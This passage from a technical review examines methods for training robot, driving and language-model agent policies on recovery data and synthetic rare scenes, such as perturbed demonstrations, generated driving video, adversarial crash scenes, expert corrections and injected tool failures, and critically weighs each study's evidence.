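| Noise injection, Zhang and colleagues | Random pushes while the expert acts | The expert's intended command | All recorded runs |
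| *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* | Displacements around recorded corrections | A controller that returns to the recording | Smooth corrections within the accelerations seen in the demonstrations |
| RESample, Xue and colleagues | The policy's own attempts near objects | The same attempts | Valid runs that leave familiar behaviour and return to it |
| PGDG, Dai and colleagues | Random changes to a planned motion | The simulated motion, plus a short search at risky states | Successful, varied runs that deviate moderately |
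| CARE, Xiao and colleagues | Errors drawn from past failures | A motion planner, or a person on the real robot | Short corrections that reach the goal of the current stage |

PGDG has the strictest test of success because it requires the entire task to succeed. CARE's corrections stop once the current stage reaches its goal, which uses fewer resources and gives the learner short, focused examples. But a correction can reach that goal and still leave the robot badly placed for the next stage. For example, the arm may pick up a fallen cup by the rim and then be unable to set it upright.

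A return to familiar behaviour is weaker evidence of recovery, because the robot's behaviour may still look familiar after something has gone wrong. For example, a robot that misses a bowl may still move smoothly towards the plate, as it would in a demonstration. If the coverage function gives too little weight to whether the gripper holds anything, it could count this run as a recovery. The acceleration limits in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* keep corrections smooth, but a smooth correction can still hit an obstacle. Such collisions may be one reason why large displacements eventually hurt performance in the paper's cluttered scenes, though the experiments don't separate them from other causes.

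Filters can also hide the hardest parts of a hole. If a simulator finds a successful recovery from 900 of 1,000 displaced states, a strict filter removes the other 100. Some of these may be impossible to recover from, so removing them does no harm, but others may need a better search. An engineer who sees only the successes left in the filtered dataset may conclude that it covers the whole region. A list of the rejected states is worth keeping so that engineers can retry a sample of them with a stronger planner or a human operator.

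### How much the recovery data helps

Xue and colleagues also tested random actions in their control on LIBERO's spatial tasks. Adding the same share of random-action data raised success by 4.5 points, less than adding either the policy's ordinary runs or the selected recoveries, although the differences are small.

Their main experiments show larger gains, but these are harder to interpret. Across four groups of LIBERO tasks, the average success of one small policy rose from 77.0% to 89.0%. It improved most on long tasks, from 73.5% to 92.5%, which makes sense if early deviations ruin later stages. Two stronger policies gained about two points each on average. All three also trained for longer after the new data was added, so the comparison with the original policies mixes the effects of the data and the extra training. On a real arm, average success over four tasks rose from 40.0% to 56.3%.

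The per-group results are a rough way to check whether performance fell on other tasks. One of the stronger policies, π0, gained 7.6 points on long tasks but fell from 97.6% to 96.4% on tasks that vary the object. The drop could be chance, but an average over all groups would have hidden it.

Dai and colleagues report the largest gain, in a task where two robot arms rotate a box. A policy trained on copies of the demonstration with the box in different positions succeeded 38% of the time in simulation and 35% on a real robot. With new recovery movements in the training data, success rose to 93% in simulation and 82% on the real robot. Training used only simulated data in both cases. This suggests that for tasks with a lot of contact, varying the motion matters much more than varying the starting position. Data with recovery movements also raised the success rate of GR00T, a large pretrained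 robot model, from 46% to 77%.

Xiao and colleagues controlled the amount of data more explicitly. In simulation, they trained every policy on 150 normal demonstrations plus 50 further examples for each type of error. The further examples were corrections for CARE and ordinary pieces of the task for the other policies. On seven difficult two-armed tasks, π0's average success rate was 60.7% with CARE and 39.6% without. A second policy, π0-FAST, averaged 33.1% with CARE and 17.4% without. CARE did not help on every task. When handing over a block, π0-FAST succeeded in 24% of attempts without CARE and 16% with it.

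But CARE also changes what happens while the robot is running. A language model divides the task into stages in advance, and a program monitors the scene in three dimensions, detects deviations, and signals the policy when to make a correction. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the recovery data.

Xiao and colleagues measured how much this monitoring contributed in a separate benchmark that starts each trial from a failure. All the policies trained on the same corrections, which started from displacements drawn evenly over a fixed range. The test failures were modeled on errors that policies had made. Each task had 100 trials at each of two difficulty levels.

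| Policy | Easier failures, without and with monitoring | Harder failures, without and with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| RDT-1B | 21.8%, 25.2% | 2.6%, 6.0% |
| π0-FAST | 24.4%, 32.6% | 4.6%, 10.8% |
| π0 | 38.8%, 57.2% | 15.8%, 21.2% |

For π0, monitoring raised recovery from the easier failures by 18.4 points with no change in the training data. Monitoring could account for much of the 21-point gain in the main comparison, although the tasks and starting points differ. The benchmark doesn't measure the effect of the recovery data because it has no matching policy trained without corrections.

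The easier failures include missed grasps and objects placed slightly off target, where one corrective movement is usually enough. In the harder ones, an object has tipped over or fallen, or something else occupies the place where it should go. All three policies were trained on corrections for these harder failures too, but even the best, with monitoring, recovered in only about one trial in five.

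## Making rare scenes with simulators and video models

Perturbed demonstrations cover the small errors a policy makes on an otherwise ordinary run, but they don't cover a mattress on the motorway unless one appears in the original demonstrations. To train a policy for a rare situation, an engineer may have to create the whole scene, including the road or room, the movements of everything in it, the camera images and the correct action. RoboART's edited images were enough to forecast failures, but they included no actions for a policy to learn.

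### From a recorded drive to new weather

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, present an NVIDIA pipeline that turns recorded drives into new videos. Its generator began as a general video model trained on tens of millions of clips, and NVIDIA then trained it further on about 20,000 hours of driving. The pipeline has five steps:

1. Software draws the clip's layout as the car's camera would show it, with lane lines, road edges, signs, and boxes around vehicles and people. If the clip has no such labels, an annotation model estimates them from the video.
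2. A language model rewrites the clip's caption for new conditions, such as snow, fog or night, without changing the events.
3. The generator makes a four-second video that follows both the layout and the new caption.
4. Another model adds the views from the car's other cameras, if the policy needs them.
5. A vision-language model looks for visible faults, such as vanishing objects, and discards the videos that have them. It rejected 3%.

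The recorded trajectory remains the training label, because the road and the traffic are unchanged. This avoids having to find a new correct action, but it limits what a policy can learn from the data, since every version of a recorded left turn has the same trajectory. The label may also be wrong for the new weather. A driver would take a sharp turn more slowly in snow, but the snowy video keeps the original speed.

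### A test on pedestrians and left turns

Ren and colleagues noticed that their training set of 135,000 four-second clips contained few sharp left turns and few vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. They found about 1,000 more clips of such scenes and kept 400 for testing. They trained on the rest, along with about 3,000 generated clips showing these scenes in different weather.

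The policy receives nine recent frames from the front camera and predicts the car's path over the next five seconds. The score is minADE, the minimum average displacement error. In its usual form, the policy proposes K paths, and the score is

$$\text{minADE}=\min_{k\le K}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\hat y^{(k)}_t-y_t\|,$$

where $\hat y^{(k)}_t$ is the car's position at time t on the k-th proposed path and $y_t$ is its recorded position. If one path is 0.5 metres off on average and another is 3 metres off, the score is 0.5, even if the policy would have chosen the other path.

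| Generated clips, relative to real ones | All scenes | Vulnerable road users | Sharp left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.920 | 0.774 | 1.269 |
| 0.7% | 0.917 | 0.750 | 1.265 |
| 1.3% | 0.919 | 0.697 | 1.203 |
| 2.0% | 0.923 | 0.692 | 1.186 |

With the most generated data, the error fell by about 11% for vulnerable road users and 7% for left turns, while the overall error rose by only 0.3%.

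The added real clips could explain some of this improvement if the policy in the first row trained without them. The description of the experiment implies that it trained with them, though this isn't explicit in the results. Either way, the policies in the other three rows all trained with them, and most of the improvement came between the second row and the last, so the generated clips seem to have helped.

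It is less clear why the generated videos helped, because they are new versions of a few hundred real drives and so also give those drives more weight in training. Repeating the real clips about five times would have been a natural control. Ren and colleagues did run a related test on lane detection, comparing generated videos with ordinary image filters that imitate rain, fog and darkness. With 2,000 real clips, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.532 without extra data, 0.548 with filtered images and 0.566 with generated videos, so the filters gave nearly half the gain.

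The policy results have no error bars. Without generated data, the overall error was 0.920 in this experiment but 1.026 in another that also used 135,000 clips. Ren and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is larger than either targeted gain. The error falls steadily down the table, which makes pure chance less likely, but an independent repetition would be useful, particularly since NVIDIA was testing its own tool.

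The error measure is also a poor guide to safety. Even before the repair, the policy's error was lower around vulnerable road users than overall, presumably because cars drive slowly near pedestrians and can't stray far from a predicted path. A 0.7-metre error may be harmless on an empty road but fatal beside a cyclist. The test was open-loop, so it can't show whether the car would have hit anyone.

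### Closed-loop tests with dangerous scenes

NeuroNCAP is a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings and sends another car into the policy's path from the front or side, or parks one there. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues used it to test two camera-based driving policies, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. In about 96% of each policy's collisions, its network had detected the other car, so they retrained only the part of the network that chooses the path.

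The goal was to find scenes in which each policy would crash. Searching with rendered video would be very slow, because one scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor. The search instead used a copy of the part of the policy that chooses the path, with a small adapter trained to let the copy work from an overhead description of the traffic. An optimiser adjusted another car's steering and acceleration to bring it into the path chosen by the copy. To avoid finding the same attack repeatedly, the search kept the best attack for each of 25 combinations of timing and angle.

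A second search looked for an escape path while the attacking car's motion stayed fixed. If no path kept at least 4 metres clear after a one-second reaction delay, the method discarded the scene. This removed the 15% of attacks that no driver could reasonably have avoided. For the others, the escape path became the training label, and a video model rendered 50 scenes per policy. The two original policies crashed in only 32 and 26 of their 50 scenes, so the search is imperfect.

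Seyam and colleagues compared this data with three other sets of 50 generated scenes, using the same video model and training procedure. They also trained each policy on the scenes made for the other one. Each result after training is an average over three runs.

| Added training scenes | SparseDrive, collisions | DiffusionDrive, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recoveries from the car's own deviations | 23.8% | 34.7% |
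| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses aimed at no particular policy | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks aimed at the other policy | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks aimed at this policy | 12.2% | 19.2% |

This is good evidence that choosing the right scenes matters, because every set is the same size. How much it matters depends on the policy. SparseDrive got more than three quarters of its improvement from the scenes made for DiffusionDrive, while DiffusionDrive got little more than a third of its improvement from SparseDrive's. Better labels also contributed. When Seyam and colleagues put their own escape labels on the scripted scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell to 30.8%, still well above 19.2%.

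The check on ordinary driving used nuScenes, a public set of recorded city drives. Collision rates there stayed below 0.1%. SparseDrive's average path error rose from 0.609 to 0.668 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between runs, and DiffusionDrive's barely changed. These scores were open-loop, but a closed-loop check was possible, since *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) tests policies in NeuroNCAP on 137 ordinary scenes as well as 20 dangerous ones.

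Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, found a less reliable benefit. They reconstructed 53 recorded nuScenes scenes in 3D, moved one of the recorded cars in each onto a collision course, and used a path planner to compute a swerve or a stop as the label. They then trained two policies on 100 such scenes mixed with ordinary driving. SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD's fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

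An open-loop test would have led to the opposite conclusion. On 20 new dangerous scenes, UniAD's path error after three seconds fell from 16.77 to 1.99 metres, while SparseDrive's rose from 1.97 to 2.39 metres. In the other study, the near-miss data cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate on an open-loop test of near misses from 1.67% to 0.63% but did not help the policy in closed loop. So the open-loop gains in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* are weak evidence that the policy would drive more safely.

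The repair in *CriticalScenes* also seems to have made SparseDrive worse on ordinary nuScenes scenes, where its path error at three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres and its collision rate rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. Theocharous and colleagues had no control with untargeted data. They also stopped SparseDrive's training when its closed-loop performance peaked, which may make its result look better than it would on fresh tests. The two studies' collision rates are not comparable, since the repaired SparseDrive in *CriticalScenes* crashes about as often as the original did in the other study.

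### Teaching a car to brake only when it should

Dangerous scenes can teach a policy to brake too often, because a policy that stops for everything avoids most collisions. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, guard against this with paired scenes. In one scene of each pair, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The other has the same street and vehicle but no pedestrian. A rule-based driver slows as it approaches the vehicle in both scenes, but stops only if the pedestrian appears.

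Their method also adjusts the data after each round of training. It sorts the scenes into groups b by how soon the car would reach the pedestrian, measures the failure rate m(b) in each group, and divides the next round's scenes in proportion:

$$q(b)=\frac{\max\{m(b),\epsilon\}}{\sum_{b'}\max\{m(b'),\epsilon\}}.$$

For example, if four groups had failure rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, they would get 160, 120, 80 and 40 of 400 new scenes. The small constant ε ensures that every group gets some scenes, even if the policy no longer fails there.

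After five rounds, the share of open-loop predictions without a collision rose from 26.1% to 57.9% for the policy AutoVLA and from 39.0% to 76.5% for another policy, ReCogDrive. Unnecessary braking stayed at or below 1.3%. Luo and colleagues found that the policy braked indiscriminately when trained without the paired scenes, so its collision-free share of 94.4% was not a better repair.

Both policies learned to slow down before the parked vehicle, but their braking once the pedestrian appeared remained limited. On a real car, ReCogDrive passed safely in 4 of 5 runs, up from 1 of 5 before the repair. This improvement is encouraging because ReCogDrive had no extra training on real roads, but with only ten runs in total, the difference could be chance.

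### Replaying a robot's failure

A physics simulator can also create missing scenes, and it computes their outcomes from rules of motion and contact. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) uses one to learn from individual failures of a household robot.

Fail2Progress retrains the robot's skill-effect model, which predicts how an action such as a push will change the relations between objects, rather than training a policy directly. A planner uses these predictions to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In one failure, the model did not predict that capsules inside a cup would move with the cup, so the plan put things in the wrong places. Labels for this model are easier to obtain than labels for a policy, because the simulator only has to compute what an action does and nobody has to supply the best action.

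The method works as follows:

1. After each action, the robot compares the relations it observes with those the model predicted. A mismatch counts as a failure.
2. It rebuilds the scene in simulation from simple shapes and repeats the action. The method generates data only if the simulated outcome matches the real one.
3. It searches for 20 new scenes that have the same relations between objects as the scene before the failure.
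4. For each scene, it looks for an action whose outcome the model is unsure about.
5. It runs the actions in simulation and trains the model on the results.

The third step uses Stein variational gradient descent, which adjusts all the scenes together. It moves each scene $s_i$ in the direction

$$\Phi(s_i)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[k(s_j,s_i)\,\nabla_{s_j}\ln P(R\mid s_j)+\nabla_{s_j}k(s_j,s_i)\Big].$$

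Here M is the number of scenes, R is the set of relations to match, and k measures similarity and is near 1 for almost identical scenes. The first term moves the scenes towards arrangements that satisfy the relations. The second term pushes similar scenes apart, so the search doesn't return 20 copies of one arrangement.

The fourth step measures uncertainty by entropy. If the model assigns probability p to a relation, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 0.06 for p = 0.99. Entropy is low whenever the model is confident, even if it is wrong, so this measure may steer the search away from actions about which the model is confidently wrong, which can also cause failures.

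The main test was a table-organising task with objects inside other objects. The results table gives success rates in simulation for the best of three skill-effect models, which had already trained on 40,000 simulated actions.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Original model | 11% |
| 20 more ordinary examples | 13% |
| 2,000 more ordinary examples | 16% |
| Original model, with replanning after failures | 24% |
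| Targeted examples, each optimised separately | 45% |
| Random scenes for the failed action | 48% |
| Targeted examples found by repeated random sampling | 53% |
| Fail2Progress, 20 examples | 86% |

The 20 targeted examples did far better than 2,000 ordinary ones. The comparison is not quite even, because the ordinary examples were mixed into the original 40,000, while Fail2Progress made 200 passes over its new data. But the other targeted methods also fell far short of 86%, so the choice of scenes mattered as well as how heavily the model trained on them. On a real robot, the success rate for this task was around 80%. In a second simulated task, moving several objects in a container, a model retrained only on scenes with three objects succeeded in 87% of trials with three objects and 71% of trials with seven.

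Huang, Alvina and colleagues report results for the failed tasks and variations of them. Retraining a model so heavily on 20 examples could easily damage predictions it used to get right, so testing it on unrelated tasks would be important before using the method in a home.

### The circularity objection

If a video model's training data contains few accidents, the model may generate them incorrectly, and a policy trained on the resulting video will learn the mistakes. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that generative models often handle rare events poorly because real recordings contain too few of them.

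A video model's training data may include more examples of a rare scene than the policy's training data does. Tens of millions of pretraining videos probably include plenty of snow, even if a particular driving dataset contains little. This helps with weather and common objects, but less with the details of a collision.

The generator can also supply only the appearance of a scene. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, the road and the traffic come from a real drive. In the attacks on SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, a model of vehicle motion determines where the attacking car goes. The video model had trained on nuScenes alone, but it only had to draw ordinary cars in unusual positions, which is much easier than inventing a crash. Drawing an unusual object, such as a mattress on the motorway, would be a harder test.

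Conditioning on real structure works only if the structure is correct. The added clips of pedestrians and left turns had no map labels, so their layouts came from an annotation model. If that model misses a cyclist, the generated video may show an empty lane while the label still includes the swerve around the cyclist, which teaches the policy to swerve for no reason. A filter that looks for visual faults would probably accept the video.

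Engineers can also train the generator on some of the data it lacks. *ReSim* (2025) combines real driving with simulator data because real recordings contain too little unsafe behaviour, and reports that this makes its video model follow commanded actions more accurately. *M4World* (2026) uses a few clips to adapt a model of ordinary driving so that it can generate a truck hauling trees. The generated clips improved detection of the truck and left detection of ordinary objects about the same, but this tested perception, not driving.

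A physics simulator can compute an event without examples of it, but it has its own errors. Fail2Progress uses simple shapes and preset friction, and would have trouble with cloth or liquids. Replaying a real failure in the simulator can expose such errors, but a crash that has never happened can't be checked this way.

Checking for circularity requires tests that the generator didn't produce. Ren and colleagues tested on 400 real clips, so the policy didn't improve merely by learning the look of generated video. NeuroNCAP also renders its scenes differently from the video model that produced the attacks, which rules out the same explanation for the fall in collisions. Both tests contain familiar road users in uncommon situations, so they provide little evidence about inherently strange events.

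## Training language-model agents on the states they reach themselves

A language-model agent works through a task by sending commands to software tools and reading the results. Its situation at each step is text, so new situations can be created without rendering camera images. Correct actions are also easier to get than for a robot, because a stronger language model can read the same text and continue from there. This makes methods like DAgger much more practical.

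### How one wrong step changes the history

Suppose an agent has to fix a program that prints dates in the wrong order. It opens a file that has nothing to do with the problem, writes that it has found the bug, and changes a line. The tests still fail. The agent's next action depends on the whole session so far, which *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* writes as

$$s_t=(x,\,a_1,\,o_1,\,\dots,\,a_{t-1},\,o_{t-1}),$$

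where x is the task, $a_i$ is what the agent wrote at turn i, including any command, and $o_i$ is the result the tool returned.

A stronger agent would probably have opened the right file, so its recorded runs don't contain the false claim, the pointless edit or the test failure that followed. Undoing the edit only solves part of the problem, because the mistake stays in the agent's history, which affects every later action. A cart, by contrast, is in a familiar state again once it steers back to its path.

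Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far these histories drift apart. In this work, done at the company Scale AI, the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The students were two smaller models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, that had already learned from the expert's runs by behaviour cloning. Each model produced 50 runs on a sample of ten software-repair problems. At every turn, another network converted the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers. Lauffer and colleagues then compared the student's lists with the expert's by the Fréchet distance, whose square is

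$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here μ and Σ are the average and covariance of a group of lists. If both groups have the same covariance, the distance is the gap between their averages.

The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. When Lauffer and colleagues compared the expert's runs with each other, the distance stayed very low, so longer histories alone don't explain the increase. The exact size of the increase is unreliable because each estimate used only ten histories, far too few to measure how 4,096 numbers vary together. A large distance could also reflect a different but equally good approach rather than a harmful detour.

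### A stronger model takes over

Lauffer and colleagues generate training data from these unfamiliar histories with a method they call on-policy expert corrections:

1. The student works on a problem for a random number of turns, up to 30.
2. The expert takes over and finishes the task. It receives the full history, rewritten in its usual format, with no hint that another model took the earlier steps.
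3. Unit tests check the result, and the method discards runs that fail. It also discards runs that the student finished before the switch.
4. A simple filter removes runs with the same command three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.
5. The student trains on the expert's turns. Its own turns remain visible as context, but it doesn't learn to reproduce them.

In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The expert then located the bug, wrote a patch and tested it. The student can learn from this run how to continue after a long, unsuccessful search, which would rarely occur in the expert's own runs.

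DAgger collects only one expert action in each state, and it is hard to test whether a single action was good. Here the expert finishes the task, so the unit tests can check the outcome. But the later part of each run follows the expert's decisions, so the histories become less like the student's own as the run continues.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to write working patches for 500 real bug reports. The 32-billion-parameter student had already trained on 2,000 expert runs.

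| Further training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 full expert runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |

These comparisons control for the amount of data. With about 2,000 runs in total, replacing half of the full expert runs with corrections led to 23 more solved tasks, and with about 3,000 runs the difference was 20 tasks. Chance could account for some of these differences. The 7-billion-parameter student also solved 14% more tasks with corrections than with full expert runs. Models generated all the data, so these results support using synthetic data for an agent's own deviations, although nobody first identified a particular hole to fill.

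It is less clear that the student learned to recover. Every test run started from the beginning of a task, so the score doesn't show how often the student gets out of a given bad history. GPT-5 classified the failed runs. Before the extra training, 58.0% of the runs that ended without a patch had got stuck in a loop. That share was 50.0% after training on 3,000 full expert runs and 53.7% after training on the best mixture. If the corrections had mainly taught the student to escape from dead ends, the share would probably have fallen more.

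Lauffer and colleagues also compared early and late switches from the student to the expert, using training sets of equal size. The student solved 31.0% of the tasks after training on switches made by turn 6, 32.4% after training on switches at turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% after training on switches at turns 16 to 30. They conclude that later switches help more, but the best and worst results differ by only eight tasks, and the student solved 31.2% before any of this training.

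Their main experiments cover only software repair. They don't show whether the student became worse at unrelated work such as mathematics or ordinary conversation.

### Which turns to learn from

A run that passes its tests can still contain many bad steps. Training on every turn of the run with the 29-turn search would teach the student to search unsuccessfully for that long before finding the bug. Lauffer and colleagues tested the effect of training on such steps by including the student's turns in the training targets. In a separate experiment, they left out the filter for repetitive runs. For both experiments, they evaluated the smaller student on SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of bug reports.

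| Further training | 7-billion student, SWE-bench Lite | 32-billion student, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Expert's turns only, repetitive runs removed | 17% | 40.0% |
| Both models' turns, repetitive runs removed | 17% | 31.8% |
| Expert's turns only, repetitive runs kept | 11% | 36.4% |

Learning from its own turns cancelled nearly all of the benefit for the larger student. The difference of 41 tasks is too big to be explained by chance in the test alone. Learning from its own turns made no difference for the smaller student, and Lauffer and colleagues don't explain why. Training only on successful runs that the student had made from start to finish also severely reduced the larger student's performance and changed the smaller one's little.

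Reinforcement learning also trains a policy on its own actions, but it makes the actions from unsuccessful attempts less likely. These experiments used only successful runs, so every action in those runs became more likely, including the mistakes.

The filter removed only 3.6% of the larger student's runs and 8.5% of the smaller one's. All the removed runs had passed the unit tests, but including them in the extra training left the smaller student worse than before it. An engineer who checks only final results could easily let such runs into the training data.

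*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect from changing which turns the model is trained on. In its experiments, AI agents prepare the training data for another model. That model scored 39% on SWE-bench Verified when trained only on final actions, and 8% when trained on all turns. The agents also changed other training settings, so the choice of turns may not explain the whole difference.

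### Mixing the two models turn by turn

An alternative to ignoring the student's turns is to replace them as training targets. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* does this with a stronger model as the teacher. At every turn, the teacher writes the action it would take, $\tilde a_t$. The method then carries out the teacher's action with probability β and the student's with probability 1 − β. Whichever action it carries out, the student trains on the teacher's, by minimising

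$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(\tilde a_t\mid s_t).$$

Suppose the student acts at turn 3 and opens the wrong file. From turn 4 onwards, the history contains this mistake, so the teacher's later actions show how to respond to it. The training target for turn 3 is still the file the teacher would have opened.

There are five rounds of 512 new runs each. The teacher takes every turn in the first round, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in the other three. Even in the last three rounds, the student has only a 0.4⁵, or about 1%, chance of taking any given five turns in a row. The runs therefore contain mistakes by the student but almost never a long chain of them, although in operation the student takes every turn.

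The paper also tests a version closer to expert corrections, in which the student takes the first 0 to 40 turns and the teacher finishes. The teacher still supplies a training target for every turn, including the student's.

The students were Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in programming. The results cover 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 34 did not run on the test system.

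| Training method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student takes every turn and the teacher scores the words it produces. This is the most useful comparison because it used the same tasks and the same number of new runs and rounds. Mixing did better by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points, or about 17 to 18 tasks. The paper attributes this to the early rounds, when a weak student working alone soon gets stuck, leaving the teacher little productive work to supervise. A 4-billion-parameter student trained on a small amount of data solved 20% of a 100-task subset after mixing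 and 13% after on-policy distillation, which fits this explanation.

The main table puts supervised fine-tuning at a disadvantage. It used only 684 runs, all successful, while mixing drew on up to 2,560 and discarded only those that ended without a valid patch. A fairer test of the smaller student gave both methods the same amount of training data. Mixing reached 26% on a subset of 100 tasks, while supervised fine-tuning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%. The gap is small for a test with 100 tasks.

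The comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker still. Reinforcement learning used 293 tasks of moderate difficulty, with eight attempts at each, while the other methods used 2,338 tasks. The reward depended only on whether the final patch passed the tests, so the policy learned nothing from a task when all eight attempts failed, as with the failed grasps that Peng and colleagues studied. At a success rate of 8%, this happens about half the time. The result therefore shows that this form of reinforcement learning gave a weak student little to learn from, but it is weaker evidence about stronger students or more suitable tasks.

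The paper provides some direct evidence that mixing reduces covariate shift. It measured how much the student's word choices diverged from the teacher's in histories the student had produced. With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, whereas it stayed near 0.10 with either form of mixing.

It is unclear how far a student needs to follow its own mistakes during training. Letting it take up to 40 turns before the teacher steps in produces more realistic bad histories than turn-by-turn mixing, but both students scored lower with it. Lauffer and colleagues, however, saw a slight advantage for later switches. All these differences are 13 tasks or fewer, which is too small to settle the question.

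The other test in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* used another 100 software tasks, of which the mixed students solved 17% and 19%. The paper doesn't test unrelated abilities either.

### Tool failures made on purpose

An agent can also end up in an unfamiliar history without making a mistake. A web service may time out, reject a password or return an incomplete message. Recorded runs contain few such failures, so *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) inserts them.

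The runs start from tasks in ToolBench, a collection of exercises in using web services. A program chooses an error and the turn at which it occurs. GPT-5, acting as a teacher, then writes the rest of the run using a dictionary of more than 50 kinds of failure and suitable responses. For example, if a server is overloaded, the agent should wait and try again, but if the service rejects its credentials, it should stop and report the problem. The final dataset has about 50,000 runs, 80% of which contain failures.

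The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{rec}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{rec}}=-\sum_{t\in R}\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The first part is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict each word of a successful run from the words before it. The second part applies the same loss to R, the set of words in passages marked as recovery. When λ = 1, each word of a recovery passage that appears in both parts counts twice, which gives a short correction more influence in a long run.

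PALADIN also helps the agent while it works. When a tool fails, a program looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applies the response stored with it. Vuddanti and colleagues tested the system with and without this lookup. They also tested models trained only on ToolBench's successful runs, and a version of the existing method CRITIC that offers the agent a list of possible responses after an error. The table shows the share of failures each agent recovered from.

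| Model | No training | Trained on successful runs | CRITIC | PALADIN without lookup | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Only the column without lookup shows whether training repaired the policy, because only there does the model have to rely on what it learned. Recovery training clearly did better than training on successful runs for three of the four models, but Llama did no better with 50,000 recovery examples than with ordinary ones. CRITIC beat the trained models in every row when they had no lookup, so a list of sensible responses apparently helped more than the training did. These comparisons assume that Vuddanti and colleagues used the same test with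 and without lookup, as their matching figures for the complete system suggest.

GPT-5 wrote the recoveries in the training data, simulated the tools in the tests and graded the results. A model that learned to write recoveries in GPT-5's style might therefore score better than it would with real tools and a different judge.

Vuddanti and colleagues say that PALADIN also handles failures absent from its training. They built a test from new ToolBench tasks and errors that are not in the dictionary, and report recovery rates between 79.8% and 96.1%. But 11 of the 12 figures they give for this test are identical, after rounding, to those for the main test. Two different tests would be very unlikely to match this closely across four models, so the figures may come from the main test. They also say that the agent keeps 95.2% of its recovery performance with unfamiliar web services, but they don't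 give the scores used to calculate it. It is therefore still unclear whether the training generalises to new kinds of failure.

The PALADIN study reports no separate score for tasks in which every tool works. The failure-free runs that make up 20% of the training data should preserve the agent's ability on these tasks, but an agent that has seen so many failures may start to double-check results or repeat calls that succeeded. Gemma averaged about 3.2 steps per task with PALADIN training and 2.1 without it. The extra steps may all have been useful retries, but only a test without tool failures could show that. The study also did not test abilities other than tool use.

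### Questions written for a missing skill

When a model fails on a single question because it lacks a skill, such as reading a chart, a generator can write new questions that require that skill. *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images. Stronger models work out where the reasoning behind its wrong answers failed and write new examples that should correct the error. Filtering out poor examples left a dataset of more than 553,000.

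Models trained on this data could outperform models trained on an equal amount of additional real data, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the gain. But the two datasets differ in both who wrote the examples and how they were chosen. Answers from a strong model may be clearer or more detailed than those in real data, which could help even if the questions were chosen at random.

Isolating the value of targeting would require the same strong models to write an equal number of questions without seeing the errors, or for a different model's errors. In Seyam and colleagues' control, which used scenes made for another driving policy, the value of targeting varied greatly between policies, and the same could be true here.

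Stan and colleagues report improvements on several tasks, a broader test than measuring one skill, but these improvements do not show whether the training harmed abilities outside those tasks.

### Leaving the choice of data to an agent

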